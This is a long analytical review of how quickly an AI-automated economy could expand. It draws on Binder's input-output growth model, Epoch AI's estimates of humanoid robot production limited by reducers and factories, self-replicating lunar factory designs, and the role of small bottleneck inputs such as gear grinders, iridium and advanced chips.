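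Tearing down unneeded buildings and equipment hardly helps. Much of America's capital is in housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which a fast-growing economy would need less of. Binder lets the planner demolish such capital and reuse some of the construction work, machinery and electronics in it. Even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share, utilities double only a few months sooner, because people are still using most of these assets and houses are of little use for building factories.

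This result doesn't rule out Carl Shulman's proposal to convert car plants to make robots. A converted plant keeps much of its production line, whereas Binder's planner recovers only general components. Conversion could bring the first robots sooner, but it would do little to speed up electricity, the slowest of the key sectors in this model.

### What the model takes for granted

Binder names two opposing biases in the model. Assuming a mature automated economy from the first day makes the estimate too fast, because in practice investors might take time to redirect their money and robots would still be learning to build. Starting from today's economy makes the estimate too slow, because automation would probably have enlarged the capital-goods industries before AI could do every job.

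Binder does not estimate the size of either bias. The second depends on what firms build in the meantime. For example, a boom in data centres would expand the industries that make chips, transformers and power plants, but might add little capacity for making gear grinders.

The planner also has perfect foresight, which makes the first doubling too fast. It foresees that demand will keep growing, so it expands the machine-tool industry well before anyone needs the tools. A real toolmaker has to worry that the boom will end before a new plant has paid for itself. High prices would show firms which machines are scarce, but only after the shortage had begun.

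Foresight also lets every sector start expanding at once. Without it, a reducer maker might wait six months for firm orders from robot makers, and a grinder maker might then wait another six months for orders from the reducer maker. Work on the new grinder plant would start a year late, even if building it took no longer than Binder assumes. Long-term contracts, government guarantees, or suppliers willing to expand before orders arrive could shorten such waits.

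Treating all capital within a sector as interchangeable has a less obvious effect. For steady growth, using broad sectors slightly underestimates the growth rate. Under emergency operation, the rate is 0.71 with 71 sectors and 0.79 with 398. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder attributes a similar gap in other data to broad sectors averaging together industries with high and low growth rates.

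For the first doubling, the bias probably goes the other way. The official 71-sector tables put power transformers and household appliances in the same sector. When the planner runs that sector's plants through the night, the model can count the extra output as transformers, even if the plants make washing machines. The true starting capacity for transformers is therefore smaller than the model assumes. If only a quarter of a sector's spare capacity can make what the expansion needs, that capacity would need two extra doublings to reach the level the model starts from.

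Binder doubts that the first doubling would take much longer than seven years unless lags are very long or saving is very low. That is reasonable if each sector can expand as a whole, but an input much smaller than a sector could cause a longer delay, which the model cannot represent. In the exchange about chips described earlier, Binder accepted that the model might hide such a bottleneck, but thought that separating chips from their larger sector would be easy.

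Some evidence suggests that narrow industries could catch up quickly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates how long the capital in each industry takes to produce enough to replace itself, including what its suppliers need. For machine-tool makers, this takes 0.079 years, or about 29 days. If they had all the other inputs they needed, they could multiply much faster than the transition requires.

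This is only an upper limit on growth, and it treats machine tools as a single product, so a shortage of gear grinders would not show up. In the same essay, Binder says that robots, chips and vehicles need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, which could plausibly constrain growth more than energy does.

Finally, the model assumes that customers will accept a new supplier's parts as soon as its plant can make them. In practice, customers often test parts for months before relying on them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds commissioning time for heavy industries and chip plants, but Binder uses those more detailed lags only to calculate steady growth.

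The table suggests that adding six months of testing in every sector would delay the first doubling by about a year and a half. Most products would not need that much testing, and AI might speed it up, so this is a rough upper estimate for a six-month delay. But a delay at one essential supplier could hold up many customers who had no testing to do themselves.

Other assumptions make the estimate too slow. Every plant in the model uses today's recipes, even though Part 3 finds that cheaper ones could roughly double the steady growth rate. The model also doesn't let the United States import extra machinery. If it could buy more machine tools from Germany or Japan, it might complete its first doubling sooner, though this would not help the world as a whole unless those countries had spare capacity.

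Better recipes would affect later doublings more than the first, because firms have to design and build new plants before they can use them. Hesitant investors, mismatched equipment and untested suppliers would slow growth most early on, when the machinery sector has to grow sixteenfold. For an economy that starts with today's factories, the first doubling would therefore probably take longer than 4.3 years, and the second could well take less than 2.3.

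## Counting parts and factories: Epoch's study of robot production

Binder's sectors are too broad for the model to represent a shortage of one particular part, such as a gearbox. Denain and Rivière start from individual parts in their April 2026 study for Epoch AI. They examine how many robots the world could make within a few years if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, which would make demand almost unlimited. The study covers five kinds of robot, but parts are scarcest for humanoids and four-legged robots (quadrupeds).

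### Which part runs out first

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot to find how many robots that part would allow. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the reference humanoid has six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids. Cycloidal reducers give the same limit, with a world output of about 2 million and four in each robot. This limit is about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025.

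| Part | Humanoids per year | Quadrupeds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
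| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Encoders measure the position of a joint, and the screws convert a motor's rotation into straight-line motion. The figures for parts other than reducers are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

Other industries already buy cameras, batteries and wiring in enormous quantities, so these parts do not limit robot production. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. It also makes 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries and tens of billions of bearings, though the bearing total doesn't show how many are precise enough for a robot's joints.

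All these ceilings assume that robot makers get the world's entire supply. In 2025, humanoids used about 96,000 planetary reducers, or 3% of the total. Other customers took the rest and will still want reducers. Power Transmission Engineering's *Interact Analysis examines market outlook for gearboxes and geared motors* puts precision-gearbox makers' revenue from humanoids at $16 million in 2024 and about five times that in 2025. Even the 2025 figure was less than half of what they earned from mobile robots. Humanoid makers could outbid other customers, but until reducer makers expand, each extra humanoid leaves fewer gearboxes for those customers.

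Humanoid production has also moved closer to the ceiling since the study came out. Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026* reports an official Chinese count of about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and over 40,000 in the first half of 2026. If China makes the expected 100,000 this year, the ceiling will be only five times current output. Definitions may differ, and even the 2025 world total is uncertain. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts that total above 20,000, with most of them going to uses such as research and data collection rather than commercial work.

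### How fast reducer output could grow

Today's output of a part mostly reflects demand, and suppliers may be able to make far more with a few years' notice. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with current expansion plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock. They argue that reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, because tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres and production doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers accept low margins, invest heavily and are close to their suppliers and customers, which helps them improve designs quickly.

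There are early signs of this response. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that planetary reducers have become a key source of growth for the manufacturer Apex Dynamics. *世界机器人大会上，专家热议* (张, 2026) reports that the head of the parts maker Schaeffler's Chinese business, speaking at the 2026 World Robot Conference, described stamping a reducer part that the industry usually machines. Stamping is much better suited to large volumes. But another executive at the conference said robot makers still have to develop some components themselves because no mature product exists.

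McKinsey ranks the risks differently from Epoch. It considers strain-wave reducers harder to scale than cycloidal ones, partly because they need tighter tolerances, and is even more worried about planetary roller screws. But in Epoch's table, strain-wave reducers have twice the ceiling of cycloidal ones, and roller screws have three times the ceiling. The rankings are compatible because Epoch's ceilings measure present output, while McKinsey is judging how easily suppliers can expand. For example, if output of planetary and cycloidal reducers grew tenfold and strain-wave output kept up, reducers would allow 5 million humanoids a year. If roller-screw output only tripled over the same period, screws would be the tighter limit, at 4.5 million.

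Thread grinding may already limit the supply of roller screws. Humanoid.guide (2026), in a preview of a market report, calls it the main capacity bottleneck through 2027–2028 and says roller screws account for about a fifth of the cost of a robot's parts. As with reducers, robot makers could probably pay much more for the screws, but supply would not rise until someone added grinding capacity.

### Building the factories

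A robot maker also needs a factory to assemble the parts. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking, and Denain and Rivière take 6 to 9 months as the best case for building a robot factory in China. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and comparable projects in most Western countries take two years or more. In the West, converting a car plant is faster than building a new factory, taking 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, refitted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville for electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

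The number of factories is manageable. The American company Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot plant. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target, which gives about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 very large factories. Some 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

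This estimate assumes RoboFab will meet its production target, but it currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At 500 a year, making the same 10 million humanoids would take about 13 times as much space. Scaling up RoboFab's planned staff of 500 to fill 110 million square feet would require nearly 800,000 workers, though larger plants should need fewer people per robot. That would still be a small workforce for a world industry. But these figures exclude suppliers, whose reducer and screw plants need specialised machines as well as floor space.

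Calypso Research's *Humanoid Robotics*, an investor newsletter, also predicts that assembly will limit production first. In its optimistic near-term case, humanoid makers use only about 40% of the world's strain-wave reducer capacity, because they cannot build and ship enough robots to use more. Parts become the limit later, once the makers have expanded.

### What past demand shocks suggest

Denain and Rivière also look at how quickly industries expanded when wars suddenly raised demand. For each case, they compare the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. A factor of 2 means output doubled each year.

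| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

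Epoch takes 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, leaving out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom, and applies it to a scenario in which demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. It assumes that by then the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, an annual growth factor of 2.5. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5 to 5.5. Three years of growth at those rates brings production to between 9 and 34 million a year, which Epoch rounds to 10–30 million.

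The result depends on multiplying one growth factor by another. Humanoid production is growing quickly partly because it started from almost nothing, and the method assumes that a shock would speed up even this unusual pace by the wartime ratio. If humanoid production instead grew as fast as tank and plane production did during the war, by a factor of 1.91 to 4.47 a year, it would be between 1.4 million and 18 million at the end of 2030.

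Governments could also order whole industries to change what they made, as when American car factories switched to military vehicles. No existing industry could be converted to make synthetic rubber, and building one took four years even with huge government funding. But robots that could do most manual work might attract far more money than any of these products. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 80% chance that some state or organisation would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031, though only 31 people had taken part.

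### Humanoids a year by 2030

Denain and Rivière's final estimates are lower than the wartime comparison suggests, because they allow for the time it takes to build factories and expand reducer production. Construction would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of production at full speed. They consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable. They call 5–10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple robots.

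The lower range fits the reducer count well. If planetary reducer output quadruples to 12 million and other customers keep buying the 2.9 million they use now, enough remain for 1.5 million humanoids. The lower range is also close to an ordinary market forecast from Bank of America, which expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

The higher range requires much faster growth. If production stayed at 200,000 a year in 2028, it would have to grow five- to sevenfold in each of the following two years, faster than any case in the wartime table. If it kept to its earlier trend and reached 500,000 in 2028, it would then have to grow 3.2- to 4.5-fold a year, and the upper end of that is about as fast as American tank production grew. So the plausible range depends on existing factories and suppliers continuing to expand quickly while the new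 plants are being built. The Chinese figures for 2026 make this easier to believe, since they suggest that production could pass 200,000 well before the end of 2027.

Quadrupeds would compete for the same gearboxes. The ceilings imply that each one has four planetary reducers, and Denain and Rivière's central estimate for 2030 is 8–15 million quadrupeds a year. These and 5–10 million humanoids would need 62–120 million planetary reducers, or 21 to 40 times present output. The study's limit for reducer growth is 30 times present output, so humanoid and quadruped production could not both reach the top of their ranges.

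### Hands and simpler designs

The reference humanoid is a fairly cheap model without very dexterous hands, and its 22 reducers are near the bottom of the usual range of 20 to 40. In *BotQ*, a description of its factory, the humanoid maker Figure equates parts for 100,000 robots with 3 million actuators (the motor units that move joints), or about 30 per robot. Denain and Rivière think better hands might triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Today's supply would then be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year instead of 500,000.

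Hands could greatly reduce the number of robots that the world's supply of strain-wave reducers allows. Denain and Rivière say Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, while McKinsey counts 50 in both hands together, plus 28 in the body. If each hand actuator needed its own reducer, on top of the reference robot's 12, the supply would be enough for about 190,000 robots a year by McKinsey's count and 110,000 by Denain and Rivière's. Hands that pull their fingers with cables or screws might need fewer reducers. But finger reducers are much smaller than the rest, so existing suppliers may not be able to make them in large numbers.

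Simpler robots could avoid much of this problem. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing do not need full dexterity, and that better software can make up for crude hardware. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. This argument is good for the first few million robots but weaker for an industrial explosion, because robots that assemble machine tools or wire a new factory may need better hands than robots that move boxes.

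### Why this is not a doubling time for the economy

If yearly production of humanoids rose from 200,000 to between 1.5 and 10 million in three years, it would double every 6 to 12 months. This looks similar to Forethought's estimate that automated industry could copy itself about once a year, but even 10 million humanoids, at $30,000 each, would be worth less than 1% of America's equipment and structures.

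Denain and Rivière also assume that people run everything. They mostly set aside robots that help build robots, because such help would matter only after many capable robots were already at work, and they do not model what a superintelligent AI could do as a manager. Both omissions make their estimates too slow for a fully automated economy. In the discussion under *How quickly could robots scale up*, one participant thought superintelligence might plausibly make the expansion another five times faster. The same person wondered whether today's robots were too clumsy to help with the hardest steps, in which case people might need a decade or more before they could make even 10,000 sufficiently capable robots a year.

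More robots would not necessarily mean more production machinery. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that fast production relies on many specialised machines, each making a single motion, and that designing them and making their components can be a costly bottleneck. By this argument, the crucial step is to automate the making of production machinery, and the number of humanoids is a poor measure of progress on it.

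Comparing these figures with the robot population in Binder's transition model requires adding up yearly production. If output grew smoothly from 200,000 a year to 5–10 million after three years, and kept growing at the same rate for a fourth, the world would have made between 13 and 28 million humanoids. Binder's model passes 20 million at about the same point. The agreement is only rough support for either, because Binder's robots work in a fully automated American economy, while Epoch's come from factories around the world that people still run.

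### The machines that make the parts

Denain and Rivière's main report follows the supply chain only as far as the parts that a robot maker buys. It does not examine what limits the firms that supply reducer makers, such as the makers of gear-grinding machines. Its table also omits the magnets inside the motors. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of capacity for these magnets at 90%, and Elon Musk has said that magnet supply affected production of Optimus.

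Grinding machines could matter because reducer makers would have to buy them much faster than usual to expand quickly. Suppose they normally buy a fifth as many grinders each year as they already have, for both replacement and growth. To expand tenfold in three years, they would have to buy nine times their existing stock, or three times the stock each year, which is 15 times their normal purchases. A 30-fold expansion over the same period would require about 48 times their normal purchases.

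Whether grinder makers could meet these orders depends on how much of their output already goes to reducers. If the share is 5%, a tenfold expansion would take three-quarters of their current output, and a 30-fold expansion would take 2.4 times their current output. The tenfold expansion might be possible if car and aircraft manufacturers waited for their machines. For a 30-fold expansion, grinder makers would have to build new plants before most of the reducer plants could open. Longer working hours or stamping parts instead of grinding them would reduce the number of machines needed.

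Nobody seems to have the data to replace these assumed shares with measured ones. The Body Problem, a blog on robotics, reports that the United States imported 222,000 grinding machines in 2024 at an average price of about $608. A twelve-axis gear grinder costs far more than that, so the category must consist mostly of cheap workshop tools, and its total is almost useless for estimating the supply of precision machines. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, considers even the demand for robots and their direct components nearly impossible to estimate, because robots have no standard list of parts and supply-chain data are poor.

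## When one small input cannot expand

The most explicit work on small missing inputs comes from plans for self-reproducing factories on the Moon, where anything the factory cannot make has to come from Earth by rocket. Engineers who want a factory to copy itself need details that economists can do without when they use an input-output table, such as how many kinds of grinder or bearing are required, because a single part that the factory cannot make is enough to stop the copy.

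### Factories that copy themselves

In the summer of 1980, a team of researchers designed an automated factory that would mine lunar soil and use it to build more of itself. The design, published in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), starts from a 100-tonne "seed" that uses only local materials once it has landed. The team paid close attention to closure, the share of its own parts and materials that the factory can make.

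A factory can easily achieve closure if it gets enough help. NASA's team noted that reproduction would be very simple for a robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Von Neumann, whose growth model Binder uses, had also imagined a machine with no supply chain, which copied itself by picking finished parts out of a surrounding "sea" of them.

*Feasibility*, the study's engineering chapter, describes a plan to take this help away in stages. A robot first assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and later makes other useful products too. It then receives only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so it has to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts. In the last stage, it receives only ore and soil. The team expected the work to get much harder without finished parts, and hardest in the last stage. By this standard, a plant where robots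 assemble robots from bought reducers and motors has passed only the easiest test.

To prove full closure, engineers would have to list every screw, washer and spring in the factory and show that the factory could make all of them, in the right numbers, in the time it takes to copy itself. The lunar factory was meant to copy itself in one year. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, also treats near-total closure as the most critical requirement, including the ability to make the tools that make each component.

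A later paper led by a NASA physicist, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), proposes a cheaper start. Only 7.7 tonnes of equipment would be landed at first, including excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The second generation, built on the Moon, is cruder than the first, and later ones become steadily more capable. People on Earth operate the robots in the early years. Together the printers make 4 kilograms of parts an hour. Running 70% of the time, they could make parts weighing as much as the original equipment in about four months. But early lunar alloys would be weak, so the second generation has to be two and a half times as heavy, which takes over nine months. The main scenarios allow two years per generation.

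These times assume that each printer produces 0.5 kilograms an hour, several times faster than the printers on sale when Metzger and colleagues wrote. At 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, a generation could take as long as ten years. They expect to avoid this delay by printing moulds and casting most of the parts.

Electronics make up only about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the first set, but they are the hardest thing to make on the Moon because making computer chips takes heavy, complicated machinery. The plan is therefore to import all electronics at first, make 90% of them locally by the third generation, and reach 95%, 99% and 100% over the next three. In the fastest-growing scenario, rockets deliver 41 tonnes in total and the industry grows to about 40,000 tonnes. If the industry never made its own chips, the weight of imports would have to grow exponentially along with it, and within a few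 decades the chips alone would cost too much to launch.

Making the last few per cent locally takes a lot of equipment. The lunar industry has to build dust-free laboratories before it can make chips, and the plan includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment and 10 tonnes of metal for them. Together these weigh almost twelve times as much as the whole first set. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, but it shows how an input that is tiny by weight can need a large industry to make it.

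### The ceiling from a missing part

Imagine a 100-tonne factory that could copy itself every year but makes only 96% of its own weight. The other 4% comes from outside, and the outside supplier can deliver 4 tonnes a year. Then

maximum output = imports ÷ (1 − closure) = 4 ÷ 0.04 = 100 tonnes a year.

The factory grows from 100 tonnes to 200 in the first year, as planned. It could then build 200 tonnes a year, but it has imported parts for only 100 tonnes a year. The next doubling therefore takes two years, and the one after that takes four. After ten years the factory has reached 1,100 tonnes, whereas doubling every year would have brought it to over 100,000. Machines that copied themselves twice as fast would not help, because the supply of imported parts would still limit growth to 100 tonnes a year.

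Higher closure raises the ceiling without removing it. With the share of electronics in Metzger's first set, the same 4 tonnes of imports would allow the following:

| What the factory makes for itself | Imported share of weight | Maximum output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except electronics | 5% | 80 tonnes |
| Also 90% of its electronics | 0.5% | 800 tonnes |
| Also 95% of its electronics | 0.25% | 1,600 tonnes |
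| Also 99% of its electronics | 0.05% | 8,000 tonnes |
| Everything | 0 | No limit from imports |

While imports are fixed, yearly output can double each time the imported share halves. An economy that doubles every year would exhaust the gain from cutting that share from 5% to 0.05% in less than seven years. If imports grow, output can grow with them, but no faster in the long run.

The world economy has full closure because it makes everything it uses. A single country lacks full closure, although Binder's model of the United States assumes that American industry can make whatever it now imports. The world as a whole faces such a ceiling only where people cannot increase the supply of an input.

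The supply of some minerals comes close to being impossible to expand. Miners produce only 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and one type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms of it per gigawatt. Even if every other user gave up iridium, manufacturers could build at most 20 gigawatts of these machines a year. Almost all cobalt is a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so its supply depends on demand for those metals.

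Binder treats such metals as more costly to produce, so the calculation cannot represent a metal whose output could not rise at all. It estimates that mines for iridium and related metals would need seven times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times today's size. Binder also points out that another type of electrolyser needs no iridium and that some batteries need no cobalt, and these alternatives probably matter more than the cost estimate.

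### An input that takes five years to expand

Firms can make more of most specialised inputs, but only after a delay, and the effect of that delay depends heavily on when one measures it.

The makers of an essential input might hold 0.01% of the economy's capital and need five years to get from paying for a new plant to producing with it. If the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year, close to Binder's estimate, it expands by a factor of e^(0.6 × 5), or about 20, in that time. By the lag formula described earlier, the input's capital becomes 20 times as costly, so its share rises from 0.01% to about 0.2%. The steady growth rate falls from 0.6 to 0.599.

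If every plant making this input is already busy on the first day of the boom, and producers need the input in fixed proportions, total output cannot rise for five years, however many robots are available. In practice, a few plants would already be under construction. In an economy that had been growing at 3% a year, these would add about 16% to the input's supply over the five years, so output could keep growing at 3%.

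The calculations differ because they make different assumptions about plants under construction. An economy that has long been growing at 0.6 a year has 19 plants under construction for each one in use. Today's economy, growing at 3%, has about one for every six in use. A steady-growth model starts with the 19 already under construction, whereas a real economy would have to start building them five years before it needed them.

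Building the extra plants early would be cheap. American fixed assets are worth about $50 trillion, so existing plants that make up 0.01% of the total are worth $5 billion, and building 19 more for each one would cost $95 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a summary of the group's recent research, puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, or over $400 billion a year. But somebody would have to order the plants years before there is any demand, and know which of thousands of inputs will run short.

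The number of such inputs matters for steady growth too:

| Inputs with a five-year wait | Share of capital | Steady growth rate | Output in the first five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.599 | Flat |
| 100 | 1% | 0.53 | Flat |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.38 | Flat |

The start of an industrial explosion depends only on the slowest essential input, regardless of its size, while steady growth depends on the total capital in all the slow inputs.

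This is why models can give different results for the same supplier. In Binder's steady-growth calculation, a maker of gear grinders accounts for a very small cost. In a count of parts like Denain and Rivière's, its customers' output this year limits robot production. A shortage would change Forethought's ratios only if it raised the price of a robot. These results are compatible because they describe the same firm before and after it has had time to expand.

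Flat output of the slow input is also the worst case. The industries that build machines might use only an eighth of it at first. If they outbid everyone else, they could grow eightfold, or three doublings, before they needed the whole supply, though other users would have to do without. Longer working hours, drawing down stocks and redesigning products would also ease the shortage.

### What finer tables add

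In Binder's results, more detailed tables show faster growth, although they might be expected to show slower growth if small inputs are the danger. With free labour and current working hours, the growth rate is 0.57 with 71 sectors and 0.61 with 398. The tables from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have 45 sectors and give 0.54 for the United States.

Binder attributes such gaps to averaging within broad sectors. For example, machine-tool makers and lawnmower makers might each have half of a sector's sales. Both need $1 of machine tools as capital for each dollar of yearly output. Per dollar of output, machine-tool makers also use up 20 cents' worth of their own industry's products, and lawnmower makers use up 60 cents' worth. A table that combines them shows an average of 40 cents, which leaves 60 cents of each dollar for new capital and gives a growth rate of 0.6. If the table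 lists them separately, the economy can stop making lawnmowers, which no factory needs, and grow at 0.8.

Separating industries can also lower the growth rate. If machine-tool makers were the ones that used up 60 cents, separating them would lower it to 0.4. The increase in Binder's figures means that, on balance, the products a fast-growing economy needs use fewer inputs than other products in the same sectors. Differences in equipment needs probably don't explain the increase, because Binder gives every narrow industry the capital intensity of its broader group.

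A more detailed table therefore makes the recipes more accurate but doesn't create scarcity, because a separate sector for gear grinders would still get all the capital it needed to keep pace.

Splitting a sector can lengthen the first doubling, as the example of transformers and washing machines showed, even if it also raises the steady growth rate.

Even the 398 sectors in Binder's table for the whole American economy are few compared with the number of different things factories make. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper from the lunar factory study, describe a production line at the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand that made mainly hoists and winches. Its six computer-controlled machine tools could make about 500 different parts.

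### Small shares and large shocks

Economists have a standard result on how much one industry matters to the whole. Bombarde and Krause (2023), in *Interdependent Total Factor Productivity in an Input-Output model*, state it in terms of Domar weights. An industry's Domar weight is its sales divided by the economy's final consumption. By Hulten's theorem,

effect on economic growth = Domar weight × change in the industry's productivity growth.

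If an industry with a weight of 0.1% becomes 10% less productive, the economy loses about 0.01% of its output. The calculation can omit the rest of the supply network, because the industry's sales already reflect how much everyone else buys from it. This is a strong argument for ignoring small suppliers, and a model that weights each supplier by cost relies on much the same reasoning.

The theorem holds for small changes. Bombarde and Krause recount an objection by the economists Baqaee and Farhi, who noticed in 2019 that the supermarket chain Walmart and all American electricity providers together have roughly equal Domar weights. If the theorem also held for large changes, losing either would do about the same damage. Losing electricity would do more, because most factories cannot run without it, while Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere.

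The theorem fails here because the weight itself changes. When an input has no good substitute, its price rises steeply as it becomes scarce, and buyers spend a growing share of their money on it. The next cut in supply then does more damage than the last. The CES function shows how much more. The table gives the loss of total output when the supply of an input that accounts for 0.1% of spending falls and all other inputs stay the same:

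| Fall in supply | Hulten's theorem | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.2 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 45% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9% | 94% | 99% |

The theorem works well for a 10% cut at both middle elasticities. A researcher who had seen only small shortages could not tell these two cases apart, even though the loss from a 90% cut is fifty times as large in one as in the other.

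An input can limit an industrial explosion without shrinking. If everything else grows tenfold and one input stays the same, its relative supply falls by 90%. If that input accounts for a thousandth of spending, total output still grows 9.9-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only 5.5-fold at 0.2. At 0.2, however much everything else grows, output cannot pass 5.6 times its starting level, or about two and a half doublings, until the input's makers expand.

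Long supply chains also pass on improvements. McNerney and colleagues divided each industry's price changes into a part from its own improvements and a part from cheaper inputs. On average, cheaper inputs cut an industry's prices by 1.65% a year, and its own improvements cut them by 1.06%. Inputs contributed more than the industry's own improvements in 64% of industries. In China, prices of electrical and optical equipment fell about 10% a year, and cheaper inputs accounted for 6.2 percentage points of that.

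In this framework, an economy's growth rate equals the average rate at which its industries improve multiplied by the average depth of its supply chains. If AI helped every industry use its inputs 1% more efficiently each year, an economy with an average depth of 2.5 would grow by 2.5% a year. So depth could speed up an industrial explosion once AI began to improve production methods. But the formula weights every industry by its sales, as Hulten's theorem does, so it describes improvements spread along the chain rather than one supplier that cannot deliver.

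An industry that lags behind might also slow progress among its customers. Bombarde and Krause show this in what they call a toy model, where industries learn from the firms they buy from. They do not estimate the size of the effect from data.

### The argument over advanced chips

Advanced chips are hard to judge as an input because they make up a small share of capital and new plants take a long time to build. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts the cost of a leading-edge factory at $10–25 billion and the construction time at two to four years. Each factory contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest features.

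The reader who raised chips in the comments under Part 1 of Binder's series thought that doubling leading-edge production every year with current technology might be difficult. The reader doubted that extra spending would be enough to expand such a complex industry, with its long lead times, by so much, and thought the limit might arrive at the fourth doubling rather than the first. The reader expected chips to hold back AI soon, before money or energy did, but not to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

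Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. This argument applies to an economy whose equipment already suits fast growth. Binder was also sceptical of a chip bottleneck during the transition, but had not studied it in detail.

Binder's case is strong for steady growth. If builders spend the money evenly over two to four years, the average dollar is spent one to two years before the factory opens. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, that makes the factory's capital 1.8 to 3.3 times as costly. Data centres are only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so the effect on growth would be small.

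The case that one small input could hold back the boom is stronger for the early years. A chip factory ordered on the first day would produce nothing for at least two years, and ASML and its suppliers might have to expand before anyone could equip it. Until then, the economy would depend on existing factories and chips already in use.

Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. An agent that never stops works over four times as many hours as a person, so if it gets as much done per hour, the range for leading models corresponds to roughly 145 to 750 million workers. The upper figure is several times the American workforce. A chip limit that arrives after a few doublings, as the reader guessed, therefore fits the estimate better than one that applies from the first day.

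Much depends on Binder's assumption about computing needs. Binder accepts that if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as the human brain, the cost could slow growth sharply, but expects the problem to fade as AI gets cheaper to run. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold gap would close in under three years, though nobody knows whether the pace will last.

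Another participant asked whether the worry concerned leading-edge chips or chips in general, since EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older chips would be much easier to expand. AI models run on leading-edge chips, while machine tools and motor controllers mostly use older ones. A shortage of EUV machines would therefore limit the number of AI workers long before it limited the number of gear grinders.

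Existing data would allow a first attempt at separating chips from the rest of electronics in Binder's model. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses new input-output tables that treat semiconductors as their own industry. But a single semiconductor industry would still combine leading-edge chips with older ones, and EUV machines would still be grouped with other machinery.

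Official figures may also understate the value of chips. Epoch AI estimates that US statistics omit most of the income that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, generates in the country, and that this lowers measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

In October 2026, Daniel Carey of Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables to see who would suffer if supplies from Taiwan stopped or if countries cut their trade ties. According to Epoch AI's summary, China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the United States. This kind of analysis can identify the industries that depend on a narrow product, which a model with one electronics sector cannot do. Estimating lost output from exposure requires a further assumption about how well those industries could manage without the chips.

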